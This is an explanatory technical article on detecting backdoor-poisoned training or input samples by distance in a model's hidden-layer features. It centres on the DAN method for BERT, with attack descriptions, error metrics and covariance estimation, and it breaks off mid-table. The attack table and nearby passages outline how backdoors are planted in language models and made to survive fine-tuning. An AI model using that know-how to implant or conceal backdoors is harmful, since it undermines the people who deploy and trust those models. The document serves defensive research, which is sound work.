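# Detecting backdoored samples by distance in a model's intermediate features

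## Backdoor poisoning and how its detection is measured

A backdoor is a behaviour that an attacker plants in a machine-learning model and that appears only when the input contains a trigger chosen by the attacker, such as a word, a sentence, a writing style or an image pattern. On other inputs the model works as its owner expects. Backdoor poisoning plants the behaviour during training, most simply through doctored examples in the training data. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards institute NIST (2025) distinguishes backdoor poisoning from poisoning that degrades a model on all inputs. General degradation usually shows up in ordinary accuracy figures, but a backdoor can go unnoticed because it affects only a small set of inputs that the owner has no particular reason to try.

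Suppose a company trains a classifier to sort film reviews into positive and negative. An attacker who can contribute training data takes some negative reviews, inserts the meaningless token "mn" somewhere in each, and changes their labels to positive. The classifier learns to recognize praise and complaint from the clean reviews, but it also learns from the altered ones to associate "mn" with the positive label. It then classifies a scathing review as positive if the review contains "mn" and as negative otherwise. Positive is the attacker's target label, and any review that contains the token, in training or afterwards, is a poisoned sample.

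Chen, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Expose Backdoors on the Way*, ran almost exactly this attack on BERT, a widely used pre-trained language model. They poisoned 10% of SST-2, a collection of about 7,000 training sentences from film reviews. The resulting classifier gave the target label to every sentence with the trigger. It still classified 91.36% of clean test sentences correctly, compared with 91.60% for a classifier trained on clean data, so checking its accuracy on clean sentences would not have revealed the backdoor.

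In *SoK*, a survey of 183 papers on backdoor defences, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) write a poisoned sample as x̂ = φ(x, t), where x is the clean sample, t the trigger and φ the procedure that combines them. If M of N samples are poisoned, the poisoning rate is ε = M/N. An attack that also changes labels, like the one on film reviews, is a dirty-label attack. In a clean-label attack, the attacker poisons only samples that already belong to the target class and leaves their labels unchanged. NIST regards this as the realistic case wherever someone else does the labelling, for example when attackers submit files to a malware database and antivirus software assigns the labels. However, a clean-label backdoor is harder to implant, because the rest of the sample already points to the right label and the model relies less on the trigger.

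### Hidden layers and intermediate features

A neural network turns an input into an answer through a series of layers, each of which takes in a list of numbers and computes a new one. The layers between the input and the final answer are called hidden layers, and the list that a hidden layer produces for an input is that input's intermediate features at that layer. Chen and colleagues used a version of BERT with twelve layers. Each layer produces a vector of 768 numbers for every word or word fragment, and for a special marker at the start of the text that the classifier bases its prediction on. Chen and colleagues read the marker's vector, so each review is a point in a 768-dimensional space at each of the twelve layers.

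A triggered review contains negative words, but the backdoored model classifies it as positive. Somewhere in the model's layers, the trigger has to override the words. Feature-level detectors rely on this override changing the features enough that poisoned and clean samples form distinct groups, an assumption called latent separability. Input-level filters and perturbation tests do not use the hidden layers. The filters examine the text or image itself, for instance how unusual its words are, and the tests alter the input and record how the output changes.

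### Screening inputs and screening training data

"Detecting poisoned samples" can mean screening inputs to a deployed model or cleaning a training set, and the literature does not always distinguish the two. Chen and colleagues' overview lists Spectral Signatures, a feature-based method from 2018, among the defences that screen inputs. *SCR* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) correctly lists it among those that clean a training set.

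Input screening is done by a user who has a trained model from a source they do not trust. Chen and colleagues designed DAN for a user who cannot afford to train a large model from scratch. DAN measures how far an input's features lie from those of clean text at every layer. The user downloads a model, perhaps fine-tunes it (continues its training on a small dataset of their own), and deploys it. They can read the model's hidden layers and have a small clean reference set, but cannot access the data on which the supplier trained the model. Chen and colleagues also assume there is a label worth protecting, such as "not spam" in a spam filter, which is probably the attacker's target. In *BadActs* (Yi, Chen and colleagues, 2024), the defender knows neither the trigger nor the target label. Operators of large language models still face much the same limits. In *SpecGuard* (2026), the defender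 has a little harmless traffic for calibration, but no trigger, poisoned examples or training data.

A developer screens a training set before training the final model. In Yang and colleagues' setup, the developer sees every training sample with its label and chooses the architecture and training procedure, but does not know whether anyone has poisoned the data or, if so, how much of it, by what method or towards which class. The developer usually trains a temporary model on the whole suspect set, including any poisoned samples, then runs the training samples through it and reads their features at a hidden layer. The developer removes the samples whose features look abnormal and trains the final model on the rest.

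Yang and colleagues give most of the detectors in their comparison 30 clean samples per class, but two, FLARE and SPECTRE, need none. *Two Sides of the Same Coin* (2026), which proposes filtering out poisoned samples over several rounds of training, describes working without a clean reference set as the most practical setting and an exceptionally difficult one.

A defender's task depends largely on what the attacker released. Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Evaluation of Textual Backdoor Learning*, distinguish attackers who release a dataset, a general pre-trained model, or a model already fine-tuned for a task. Filtering the training data helps only against a poisoned dataset, but input screening can be used in all three cases because it needs only the model and its inputs.

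A score built to screen inputs cannot be applied unchanged to training data. The developer first has to train the suspect model, and that model has to learn the backdoor. If training fails to connect the trigger with the target label, there is little reason to expect triggered samples to have unusual features. Yang and colleagues restrict their main comparison to attacks that succeed more than 80% of the time.

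The harder problem is that the model was trained on the same samples it is now used to check. Training pulls samples towards the class on their label, so clean training samples may lie closer to their class than clean samples the model wasn't trained on. A threshold set on unseen reference samples may then be wrong for the training set. Chen and colleagues found a milder form of this problem in DAN. When they used the same clean samples to estimate the distribution of features and to calibrate the distances, the false alarm rate on those samples no longer matched the rate on test data. They now hold back 20% of the reference set for calibration. Yang and colleagues address a related problem by scoring each reference sample against a set that excludes it. For training data, a developer could also split the suspect set, train on one half and score the other. The model would still learn the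 trigger as long as the poison is spread over both halves.

Labels also need different handling. An incoming review has only the class the model predicts, while a training sample has a label that the attacker may have changed. Yang and colleagues compare each sample with clean references of its stated class, so a complaint relabelled as positive is compared with clean positive reviews. Finally, the developer can examine the whole training set at once and look for many samples displaced in the same direction, as their method does. A user who screens inputs as they arrive must judge each one alone and, as Abad and colleagues note, usually has little time.

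### The attacks that recur

If an attacker releases a backdoored model, a user's fine-tuning can erase the backdoor. Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020) showed in *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models* that a backdoor planted with their method, RIPPLES, can survive fine-tuning, with success rates as high as 100%. Li, Song and colleagues (2021) observed in *Backdoor Attacks on Pre-trained Models by Layerwise Weight Poisoning* that fine-tuning erases backdoors in the higher layers, so they planted theirs in the first layers. Both attacks appear below with the others that detection experiments use most.

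| Attack | What the attacker does |
|---|---|
| Rare word (BadNet-RW, badnets) | Inserts a token such as "cf", "mn" or "bb" into training texts and relabels them |
| Inserted sentence (BadNet-SL, addsent) | Does the same with a whole sentence, such as "I watch this 3D movie" |
| RIPPLES | Uses rare words, and adjusts the model's weights so that the backdoor survives fine-tuning |
| Layer-wise poisoning (LWP) | Uses rare words, and trains the backdoor into the early layers |
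| Embedding poisoning (EP) | Changes only the trigger word's embedding, the vector by which that word enters the model; a variant, DFEP, needs no data from the task |
| Syntax (synbkd) | Rewrites texts to fit one sentence pattern, such as a subordinate clause, a comma, a subject and a predicate |
| Style (stylebkd) | Rewrites texts in one style, such as that of the Bible |
| Image patch (BadNets) | Puts a fixed patch on the image |
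| Blended pattern (Blended) | Mixes a fixed pattern into the image |
| Warping (WaNet) | Bends the image slightly |
| Clean-label (SIG, LC) | Alters images already in the target class: SIG adds a wave pattern, LC suppresses natural features so that the model leans on the trigger |

The attacks in these rows vary widely in how hard they are to defend against. A filter can find and delete a rare word. Yi and colleagues point out that syntax and style triggers leave no particular word to delete, because the trigger is the way the whole text is written. Clean-label attacks remove another clue, the mismatch between content and label. Abad and colleagues found that the great majority of defence papers had tested only against dirty-label attacks, so good published results often concern the easier cases.

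### Error rates

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered inputs that activate the backdoor. If the attacker inserts "mn" into 100 negative reviews and the review classifier labels 96 of them positive, the ASR is 96%.

Now a detector screens the reviews that the model has labelled positive: these 96 and, say, 200 clean ones.

| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned | 84 | 12 | 96 |
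| Clean | 10 | 190 | 200 |

The false acceptance rate (FAR) is the share of poisoned samples that the detector lets through, 12/96 or 12.5%. The false rejection rate (FRR) is the share of clean samples that it flags, 10/200 or 5%. Work on training sets usually reports a true positive rate (TPR) and a false positive rate (FPR), and the conversion is short:

TPR = 1 − FAR = 87.5%

FPR = FRR = 5%

Of the 100 triggered reviews, 12 both fool the model and pass the detector, so the attack still works 12% of the time.

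The conversion holds only if both rates count the same samples. Chen and colleagues count only samples that the model assigns to the target class, because a triggered review still labelled negative has done no harm. Yang and colleagues count every poisoned sample in the training set. If the detector above also examined the four triggered reviews that failed and flagged one of them, its TPR by Yang and colleagues' count would be 85/100, or 85%.

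Most detectors produce a score, and the defender chooses the threshold above which a sample counts as poisoned. Defenders commonly fix a tolerable FRR on clean reference data and accept whatever FAR results. Chen and colleagues allow 5%. Yi and colleagues allow 20%, but their defence tries to repair flagged inputs instead of simply rejecting them, so a false alarm does less harm. The FRR on new data will differ somewhat from the chosen one. In Chen and colleagues' main experiments on BERT, DAN's FRR ranged from about 4.5% to 7.7%.

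AUROC does not depend on a choice of threshold. It is the probability that a random poisoned sample scores higher than a random clean one, so 50% is chance and 100% is perfect separation. Suppose three poisoned reviews score 9, 6 and 3, and four clean ones score 5, 4, 2 and 1. The poisoned review scores higher in ten of the twelve possible pairs, so the AUROC is 83%.

A detector can have a high AUROC and still perform poorly, because a defender has to choose one threshold and AUROC averages over all of them. If half of the poisoned samples score above every clean sample and the other half score above exactly 90% of clean samples, the AUROC is 0.5 × 100% + 0.5 × 90% = 95%. But a threshold with an FRR of 5% lies above the scores of the entire second half, so the detector misses those samples and the FAR is 50%. Chen and colleagues report FAR at a chosen FRR, while Yi and colleagues report AUROC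 for the same kind of detector, so their results cannot be compared directly.

For training sets, the rarity of poisoned samples also matters. In a set of 50,000 images with a poisoning rate of 1%, a detector with a TPR of 99% and an FPR of 2% removes 495 of the 500 poisoned images and 990 clean ones, so two thirds of the images it discards are clean. Neither rate is enough to determine whether this loss matters or whether the five remaining poisoned images can plant the backdoor. Yang and colleagues therefore also retrain a model on the remaining samples and measure its accuracy on clean images and its attack success rate.

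## How the distance-based anomaly score is computed

DAN gives each incoming text a distance-based anomaly score, taken from the layer where the text looks most unusual. Computing the score requires running the text through the model only once.

### From features to a score

For a text x, Chen and colleagues let fᵢ(x) be the start marker's vector of 768 numbers after layer i, where i runs from 1 to 12.

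The user first has to establish what clean features look like. They take 80% of the clean reference set and compute, at every layer, a mean vector for each class and one covariance matrix for all classes together:

cᵢⱼ = (1/Nⱼ) ∑ fᵢ(x), summed over the clean samples of class j

Sᵢ = (1/N) ∑ (fᵢ(x) − cᵢⱼ)(fᵢ(x) − cᵢⱼ)ᵀ, summed over all clean samples, where j is the class of x

Nⱼ is the number of clean samples in class j, and N is the total across all classes. The covariance matrix Sᵢ describes how much clean features vary around their class mean in each direction and which entries tend to rise and fall together.

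When a text x arrives, the detector computes at each layer

dᵢ(x) = minⱼ (fᵢ(x) − cᵢⱼ)ᵀ Sᵢ⁻¹ (fᵢ(x) − cᵢⱼ)

This is the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class mean. Multiplying by the inverse covariance divides each deviation by the variance of clean texts in the same direction. A small deviation in a direction where clean texts hardly vary can therefore add more to the distance than a large deviation where they vary a lot. The minimum covers every class, including those the model did not predict, so a text gets a high value only if it is far from all the class means.

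The remaining 20% of the reference set is for calibration. The user computes dᵢ for these held-out clean samples and records the mean μᵢ and standard deviation σᵢ at each layer. DAN expresses a new text's distance in these units and takes the largest value over all layers:

zᵢ(x) = (dᵢ(x) − μᵢ) / σᵢ

DAN(x) = max(z₁(x), …, z₁₂(x))

Finally, the user sets the threshold so that it rejects 5% of clean validation samples, a false rejection rate (FRR) of 5%. Chen and colleagues have roughly 1,000 clean validation sentences for SST-2, so they use about 800 to estimate the means and covariances and 200 to estimate μᵢ and σᵢ. Such small samples also make the threshold imprecise. If a user set it on 200 sentences, ten of them would lie above it, and the FRR on new sentences would typically differ from 5% by about 1.5 percentage points.

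### A worked example

Suppose a model has only two hidden layers, A and B, and layer A produces just two numbers for each text. At layer A, clean positive reviews average (0, 0) and clean negative reviews average (4, 0). Around these means the first number has a variance of 1 and the second a variance of 0.25, with no correlation between them. A review arrives whose features at layer A are (1, 1.5). Its squared Mahalanobis distances are

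to the positive mean: 1²/1 + 1.5²/0.25 = 1 + 9 = 10

to the negative mean: (−3)²/1 + 1.5²/0.25 = 9 + 9 = 18

The smaller of the two is 10, so d = 10 at layer A. The second number contributes 9 of that 10, because the review is three standard deviations from clean reviews of either class there.

Euclidean distance ignores the difference in spread. The backdoored review's Euclidean distance to the positive mean is √(1 + 2.25), or about 1.8. A clean review at (1.8, 0) is equally far away, although it is less than two standard deviations from the mean in a direction where clean reviews vary widely. If the features follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, about 9% of clean positive reviews are at least this far from their mean by Euclidean distance, compared with fewer than 1% by Mahalanobis distance. A user who accepts an FRR of 5% would therefore miss the backdoored review with Euclidean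 distance but catch it with Mahalanobis distance.

At layer B the same review has a squared Mahalanobis distance of 45. Held-out clean reviews average 40 at this layer, so the review's distance is only slightly above average, even though 45 is much larger than 10.

| | Layer A | Layer B | Maximum | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean mean and standard deviation | 2 and 2 | 40 and 10 | | |
| Raw distance of the review | 10 | 45 | 45 (from B) | 27.5 |
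| Normalised distance | 4 | 0.5 | 4 (from A) | 2.25 |

The raw maximum is 45, an ordinary value for layer B, so the anomaly at layer A has no effect on it. The raw mean is 27.5, only a little above the 21 that a typical clean review would get, because layer B contributes most of both means. After normalisation, the maximum is 4 and comes from layer A, where the review is four standard deviations above the clean average. The normalised mean is 2.25, which is also high, but in a deeper model with one layer at 4 and eleven at 0.5, it would fall to 0.79 while the maximum would still be 4.

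### Origins in out-of-distribution detection

DAN is based on a distance measure from work on out-of-distribution detection, which tries to recognize inputs unlike a model's training data. In *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, Lee et al. (2018) scored images by their Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class mean, using one covariance matrix for all classes.

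They justified the shared covariance by a connection to softmax, the last step of most classifiers, which turns features into class probabilities. Suppose the features f of each class follow a Gaussian distribution with its own mean cⱼ and a common covariance S. Leaving out a constant, the logarithm of the probability density for class j is

−½(f − cⱼ)ᵀS⁻¹(f − cⱼ) = −½fᵀS⁻¹f + cⱼᵀS⁻¹f − ½cⱼᵀS⁻¹cⱼ

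The first term on the right is the same for every class, so it cancels when comparing classes. The other two are linear in f, as in a softmax classifier. A classifier can therefore be very confident about an input that lies far from all clean data. In the worked example, the review at (1, 1.5) has distances of 10 and 18 to the two class means, and a review at (1, 0) has distances of 1 and 9. The difference is 8 in both cases. If the classes are equally common, a softmax classifier therefore gives both reviews the same odds of about 55 to 1 in favour of positive, and only the distances distinguish them.

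Lee and colleagues trained an image network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of ten kinds of object, then tested it on photographs of house numbers. They set the threshold to accept 95% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images. A detector based on the classifier's confidence rejected 32.47% of the house numbers, and the Mahalanobis distance at the final features rejected 54.51%. Combining the distances from several layers raised this to 91.45%, so most of the improvement came from adding the other layers. They combined the distances in a weighted sum, learning the weights from validation samples by logistic regression. DAN takes a maximum over the layers instead, which requires no learned weights, since its users have no poisoned samples to learn them from.

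The method also works on text. In *Revisiting Mahalanobis Distance for Transformer-Based Out-of-Domain Detection*, Podolskiy, Lipin and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa to classify requests to a dialogue system, then tested whether the distance could identify requests that the system did not support. On CLINC150, a dataset with 150 kinds of supported request, RoBERTa with Mahalanobis distance reached an AUROC of 98.4%, compared with 97.1% for RoBERTa's confidence. Every version of Mahalanobis distance they tried beat Euclidean distance by a wide margin.

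To find out why, Podolskiy and colleagues rewrote the distance in terms of the principal directions of the clean data, along which the features are uncorrelated:

d(x) = minⱼ ∑ₖ yₖ²/λₖ

Here yₖ is the input's deviation from the class mean along direction k, and λₖ is the clean variance along that direction. After fine-tuning, clean requests clustered tightly around their class means. Because there were far fewer classes than dimensions, the clean features lay almost entirely in a small subspace. Unsupported requests deviated from it in the remaining directions, where λₖ is small and even a modest deviation adds a lot to the score. Podolskiy and colleagues did not see this pattern in RoBERTa before fine-tuning.

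DAN applies the same distance to poisoned texts, which are less foreign to the model's training than an unsupported request or a picture of a house number. A review with a trigger is otherwise ordinary, and the attacker trained the model to classify it confidently, so its features could in principle lie in the middle of the target class. Chen and colleagues therefore measured how well the distance separates poisoned from clean texts at each layer.

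### Differences between layers

BERT was attacked on SST-2 in six ways, with "positive" as the target label. The AUROC of the raw distance dᵢ was computed at every layer and is given as a percentage.

| Layer | Rare word | Inserted sentence | RIPPLES | Layer-wise poisoning | Embedding poisoning | DFEP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54.47 | 49.96 | 50.57 | 100.00 | 99.93 | 54.21 |
| 2 | 53.97 | 36.58 | 49.98 | 100.00 | 100.00 | 55.49 |
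| 3 | 59.11 | 49.06 | 52.36 | 100.00 | 100.00 | 83.28 |
| 4 | 81.53 | 44.24 | 52.21 | 100.00 | 100.00 | 70.86 |
| 5 | 95.64 | 52.43 | 62.36 | 100.00 | 99.99 | 81.22 |
| 6 | 93.25 | 89.72 | 99.23 | 100.00 | 99.94 | 99.01 |
| 7 | 100.00 | 99.65 | 98.27 | 99.99 | 99.76 | 99.75 |
| 8 | 100.00 | 99.37 | 99.02 | 99.92 | 99.13 | 99.59 |
| 9 | 100.00 | 99.65 | 97.77 | 99.25 | 99.84 | 99.85 |
| 10 | 100.00 | 99.86 | 84.77 | 97.25 | 96.93 | 99.74 |
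| 11 | 100.00 | 98.34 | 82.51 | 95.68 | 93.64 | 99.68 |
| 12 | 99.95 | 75.21 | 51.79 | 86.20 | 78.61 | 78.51 |

Each attack is almost perfectly detectable at some layer, but that layer varies by attack. For RIPPLES, the AUROC peaks at 99.23% at layer 6 and falls to 51.79%, practically chance, at layer 12. For layer-wise poisoning, it is 100% from the first layer, as one might expect of an attack that trains the backdoor into the early layers. However, the part of the model that the attacker changes does not always predict where the anomaly appears. Embedding poisoning and DFEP both alter only the trigger word's embedding, but at layer 1 the AUROC is 99.93% for embedding poisoning and 54.21% for DFEP.

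For five of the six attacks, separation drops sharply at layer 12, the layer on which the classifier bases its prediction. This is probably because a triggered review has to resemble a positive one there for the attack to work, so it ends up closer to clean positive reviews. For the inserted-sentence attack, the AUROC at layer 2 is 36.58%, which means that poisoned reviews usually lie closer to the clean means than clean reviews do. The trigger was an ordinary sentence about watching a film with friends, long enough to make up a good part of a typical SST-2 text, so adding it to every poisoned review may have made those reviews more alike.

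### Results with parts of DAN removed

Chen and colleagues also removed or replaced parts of DAN and measured the false acceptance rate (FAR) on four of the attacks, again setting the threshold for an FRR of 5%. All figures are percentages.

| Version | Rare word | Inserted sentence | RIPPLES | Embedding poisoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum, normalised (DAN) | 0.00 | 0.27 | 2.80 | 0.00 | 0.77 |
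| Maximum, raw | 0.00 | 0.16 | 6.37 | 0.00 | 1.63 |
| Mean, normalised | 0.00 | 4.89 | 28.45 | 0.00 | 8.34 |
| Mean, raw | 0.00 | 0.33 | 19.17 | 0.00 | 4.88 |
| Layer 12 only | 0.03 | 88.69 | 89.49 | 100.00 | 69.55 |
| Layer 6 only | 12.80 | 76.77 | 3.02 | 0.03 | 23.16 |

Restricting the detector to one layer worsens detection by far the most. With layer 12 alone, the average FAR rises from 0.77% to 69.55%, and the detector misses every text poisoned through the embedding, even though the AUROC for that attack at layer 12 is 78.61%. With layer 6 alone, the detector does much better against RIPPLES and embedding poisoning but still misses three quarters of the texts with an inserted sentence.

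Chen and colleagues conclude from this that a detector has to combine layers. Their evidence against using layer 6 or layer 12 alone is strong, but they did not try the layers in between that look best in the previous table. At layer 8 the AUROC is at least 99.02% for all six attacks, so a detector that used only this layer might have done well on this model, although an AUROC of 99.02% is compatible with an FAR of almost 20% at an FRR of 5%. But they could identify layer 8 only because they had poisoned samples from all six attacks. A user who has only clean samples cannot compute these AUROCs, and has no reason to assume that the best layer for one model and dataset is also the best for another. Some later detectors do select layers.

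The choice between maximum and mean matters more than normalisation. RIPPLES produces a clear anomaly at layers 6 to 9, a weaker one at 10 and 11 and almost none elsewhere, so a mean over twelve layers dilutes it. But the maximum also raises the scores of clean texts, because any of the twelve layers can give a large distance by chance. If the normalised distances at the twelve layers were independent and Gaussian, the threshold for an FRR of 5% would rise from 1.64 standard deviations for one layer to 2.63 for the maximum. The actual increase is smaller because neighbouring layers are related. A mean could therefore be better at finding a slight anomaly present at all layers, but it did not do better on any of the four attacks here.

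When the score is the maximum across layers, normalisation lowers the average FAR from 1.63% to 0.77%. The whole gain comes from RIPPLES, and the raw maximum is marginally better for the inserted sentence. With the mean, normalisation makes detection worse, raising the average FAR from 4.88% to 8.34%. The raw mean gives most weight to the layers where distances vary most, and these may have been the informative ones, whereas normalisation weights all layers equally. Chen and colleagues did not test this explanation. Their statement that normalisation improves average performance holds only for the maximum.

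Their reason for normalising is also incomplete. They argue that raw distances are not comparable because feature vectors are longer at some layers than at others, but Mahalanobis distance does not depend on the length of the vectors. If every feature at a layer doubles, the covariance quadruples and the distance stays the same. Distances can still differ between layers, for instance because clean features have more extreme values at one layer or because the covariance estimate is worse there. Normalisation corrects for these differences whatever their cause.

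The instructions for Chen and colleagues' released DAN code list "mean" and "min" as the ways to combine layers. The minimum would be equivalent to the published maximum if the code stores distances with a minus sign, as in Lee and colleagues' confidence score, but the instructions do not include this detail. The example command selects the mean with normalisation, the version with an average FAR of 8.34%, so anyone reproducing DAN should check which version they are running.

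### Estimating the covariance from few samples

On SST-2, DAN estimates the 295,296 distinct entries of a symmetric 768 × 768 matrix at each layer from only about 800 clean sentences, then inverts the matrix.

Ledoit and Wolf (2004), in *A well-conditioned estimator for large-dimensional covariance matrices*, explain that the sample covariance matrix has no inverse when there are more dimensions than samples. When there are somewhat fewer dimensions than samples, the matrix can be inverted, but doing so greatly amplifies estimation errors. On SST-2 the ratio of dimensions to samples is 768/800 = 0.96, so the matrix is only just invertible.

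The λₖ in Podolskiy and colleagues' formula are the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix, and each is the variance along one principal direction. Ledoit and Wolf show that when the covariance is estimated from a sample, the largest eigenvalues are too large and the smallest are too small. For example, if the true variance is 1 in every direction and the ratio of dimensions to samples is 0.96, the standard formula for large matrices gives sample eigenvalues between about 0.0004 and 3.9. A deviation of 1 along the direction with the smallest eigenvalue then adds about 2,450 to the squared distance instead of 1.

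This is why the calibration samples have to be separate. For the 800 sentences used in the estimate, the squared distance to their own class mean averages exactly 768 for any data with an invertible covariance. For new clean sentences with Gaussian features, the average would be about 21,000. A user who computed μᵢ and σᵢ from the original 800 would find almost every new sentence abnormal. Real features are not exactly Gaussian, so the gap may be quite different in practice, but it has the same cause as the mismatch in false alarm rates that Chen and colleagues found.

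Holding samples back corrects the scale of the distances but does not make the covariance estimate more accurate. Noise in the estimate also increases the spread of clean distances, which makes real anomalies harder to detect. For Gaussian features and a large number n of samples in p dimensions, an anomaly in a typical direction keeps only about √(1 − p/n) of the normalised distance it would have with the true covariance. This fraction is a fifth on SST-2, 72% on IMDB (longer film reviews, with about 1,600 samples for the estimate) and 94% on a Twitter dataset (about 6,400 samples). DAN still missed the smallest share of poisoned texts on SST-2, so the anomalies there were apparently large enough to detect despite the poor estimate. The comparison is rough because the texts and tasks also differ.

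Sharing one covariance matrix between classes eases the shortage of data. Separate matrices for positive and negative reviews would each be estimated from about 400 sentences, too few for either to be invertible. Chen and colleagues chose the shared matrix to avoid overfitting, although they report that using separate ones did not significantly change performance.

A further remedy is shrinkage, which replaces the sample covariance S with a weighted average:

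S* = (1 − ρ)S + ρmI

Here I is the identity matrix, m is the average of the eigenvalues of S, and ρ is a number between 0 and 1. The second term describes data that vary equally in all directions. Shrinkage leaves the principal directions unchanged and moves each eigenvalue towards m. With ρ = 0.1 and m = 1, the eigenvalue of 0.0004 becomes about 0.1, and a deviation of 1 along that direction adds about 10 to the squared distance, down from 2,450.

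Ledoit and Wolf derive the best value of ρ from two quantities. Let β² be the expected squared error of the sample covariance, and α² the squared difference between the true covariance and mI, with m now the average of the true eigenvalues. Then

ρ = β² / (α² + β²)

When there are many samples, β² is small and the covariance estimate should be shrunk very little. It should be shrunk a lot when samples are few, unless the true covariance is very unlike the identity. Neither β² nor the true covariance's distance from the identity is known in practice, but Ledoit and Wolf show how to estimate the ratio from the data without assuming that the data are Gaussian.

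Chen and colleagues' formula uses the plain sample covariance. In *Few-Shot Out of Domain Intent Detection with Covariance Corrected Mahalanobis Distance*, Talur, Smirnov and Missault (2023) tested what shrinkage adds for features of the same size. Like Podolskiy and colleagues, they tried to detect unsupported requests. They fine-tuned RoBERTa on a handful of examples per class and estimated the covariance from the same examples. In an initial experiment on the ROSTD dataset, a model trained on only 60 examples reached an AUROC of 84.98% with a covariance estimated from those examples and 98.92% with one estimated from about 30,000. Most of the improvement came with the first 400 samples. The model's features were therefore good enough to separate supported from unsupported requests, and most of the errors came from the covariance estimate.

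They then compared the plain estimate with shrinkage at a fixed ρ of 0.1:

| Dataset | Samples for the covariance | AUROC, plain (%) | AUROC, shrinkage (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROSTD with 3 classes | 15 | 71.39 | 94.94 |
| SNIPS | 25 | 76.63 | 90.23 |
| ROSTD | 60 | 85.13 | 94.39 |
| CLINC150 | 750 | 94.34 | 94.84 |
| CLINC150 | 1,500 | 96.07 | 96.05 |

With a few dozen samples, shrinkage makes a very large difference. With 750, close to the number available to DAN on SST-2, it adds half a percentage point, and with 1,500 it adds nothing. Ledoit and Wolf's choice of ρ gave almost the same results as the fixed value. Shrinkage would therefore probably matter most to a DAN user with a much smaller reference set than Chen and colleagues had. However, Talur and colleagues tested unsupported requests, not poisoned texts.

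Shrinkage is also used outside text classification. *Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection* (2026) computes the distance for objects that a model has located in an image. It uses class means and one shared covariance, as DAN does, and applies Ledoit and Wolf's estimator before inverting the covariance. *ReMaD* (2026) instead leaves out the directions with the smallest eigenvalues, where the variance is lowest, on the grounds that they contain mostly noise, which the inverse would magnify.

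Both remedies can remove real signal along with the noise. Podolskiy and colleagues found that unsupported requests stand out in the directions where clean data varies little, which are the directions these remedies affect most. In the worked example, the review's anomaly lies almost entirely in the second number, which has the smaller variance. Shrinkage with ρ = 0.1 lowers its squared distance from 10 to 8.9. Complete shrinkage, with ρ = 1, lowers it to 5.2 and makes the measure equivalent to Euclidean distance. Leaving out the second number reduces the distance to 1, which makes the review look normal.

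## What theory says about why poisoned samples separate

Chen and colleagues measured six attacks on BERT and found that each left poisoned texts far from clean ones in at least one layer. Whether a detector can rely on this separation for other attacks and models depends on what causes it.

### Two informal explanations

The usual explanation is that a trigger has to be strong enough to outweigh the rest of the input. Yu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection*, write this as an inequality for a model's last layer. For each class j, that layer multiplies the features f(x) by a weight vector wⱼ and adds a constant bⱼ, and the class with the highest result wins. If a trigger changes the features from f(x) to f(x) + δ, the target class t beats class j by a margin m only if

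(wₜ − wⱼ)ᵀf(x) + (wₜ − wⱼ)ᵀδ + (bₜ − bⱼ) ≥ m

For a scathing review with "positive" as the target, the first term is well below zero because the wording favours "negative", so the other two terms must outweigh it. Unless the model has unusually large weights or a large constant for the target class, δ must be large.

This explains why a trigger has to change the features, but not why the changed features should look abnormal. Suppose a model has two features at its last layer, one that measures how favourable the wording is and one that responds to the trigger. Clean positive reviews lie near (2, 0), clean negative ones lie near (−2, 0), and the score for "positive" over "negative" is the sum of the two features. To raise a negative review's score from −2 to 2, the trigger has to add 4, and adding it to either feature satisfies the inequality. If the trigger adds 4 to the first feature, the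 review moves to (2, 0), among clean positive reviews, and no detector that reads this layer can pick it out. If it adds 4 to the second, the review moves to (−2, 4), where there are no clean reviews.

Under the second explanation, (−2, 4) is the more likely outcome. The token "mn" has nothing to do with whether a review is favourable, so the model can learn a separate shortcut from the trigger to the label without changing how it processes the other words. *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (Tran, Li and Mądry, 2018) adds that training favours features that amplify the trigger, since the trigger alone is a strong indicator of the label. The features of a poisoned review then keep traces of its negative wording and also have a component that clean reviews lack.

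Some evidence suggests that models learn the shortcut separately from the main task. In *Towards a Defense Against Backdoor Attacks in Continual Federated Learning*, Wang, Hayase and colleagues (2022) trained a handwritten-digit classifier on data from many contributors. When 3% of the contributors were malicious, accuracy on clean digits reached 99% while the attack success rate was still no more than 1%. When 25% were malicious, the model learned the backdoor first. Even at 3%, the attack success rate approached 100% over 12,000 rounds of training, despite the defences the researchers tried. A developer who reads features from a model early in training may therefore find no separation because the backdoor has not formed yet.

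Neither explanation is a proof. An attacker who controls training can also push the features towards (2, 0) on purpose.

### Spectral Signatures

Tran and colleagues developed a method for cleaning training sets, Spectral Signatures, and proved a condition under which it works. The developer needs no clean reference set. They train a model on the suspect data and then take one class at a time. Let h₁, …, hₙ be the features, at a late hidden layer, of the n samples with that label, and h̄ their mean. The developer

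1. subtracts h̄ from every hᵢ and makes the results the rows of a matrix;
2. computes the matrix's top right singular vector v, which is the direction in which the features vary most;
3. gives each sample the score τᵢ = ((hᵢ − h̄)·v)²;
4. removes the samples with the highest scores, 1.5 times as many as the largest number of poisoned samples they expect;
5. trains a new model from scratch on the rest.

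The direction v is useful because a displaced group adds variance. Suppose a share ε of the class is poisoned. Let D stand for the clean samples and W for the poisoned ones, with covariances Σ_D and Σ_W, and let Δ be the difference between their means. The covariance of the whole class is

Σ = (1 − ε)Σ_D + εΣ_W + ε(1 − ε)ΔΔᵀ

The last term adds a variance of ε(1 − ε)‖Δ‖² along the line between the two means. If this variance is large compared with the ordinary variation, v points roughly along that line and the poisoned samples get the highest scores.

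Tran and colleagues' lemma gives a gap that is sufficient. Assume that neither group has a variance above σ² in any direction. If

‖Δ‖² ≥ 6σ²/ε

then there is a threshold on the distance from the overall mean along v such that less than a share ε of the clean samples lie above it and less than a share ε of the poisoned ones below it. This version is about whole distributions. For a finite training set, the constant rises from 6 to 10, and the number of samples has to grow with the number of dimensions. The required gap between the means is then:

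| Share poisoned | Gap for whole distributions | Gap for a finite training set |
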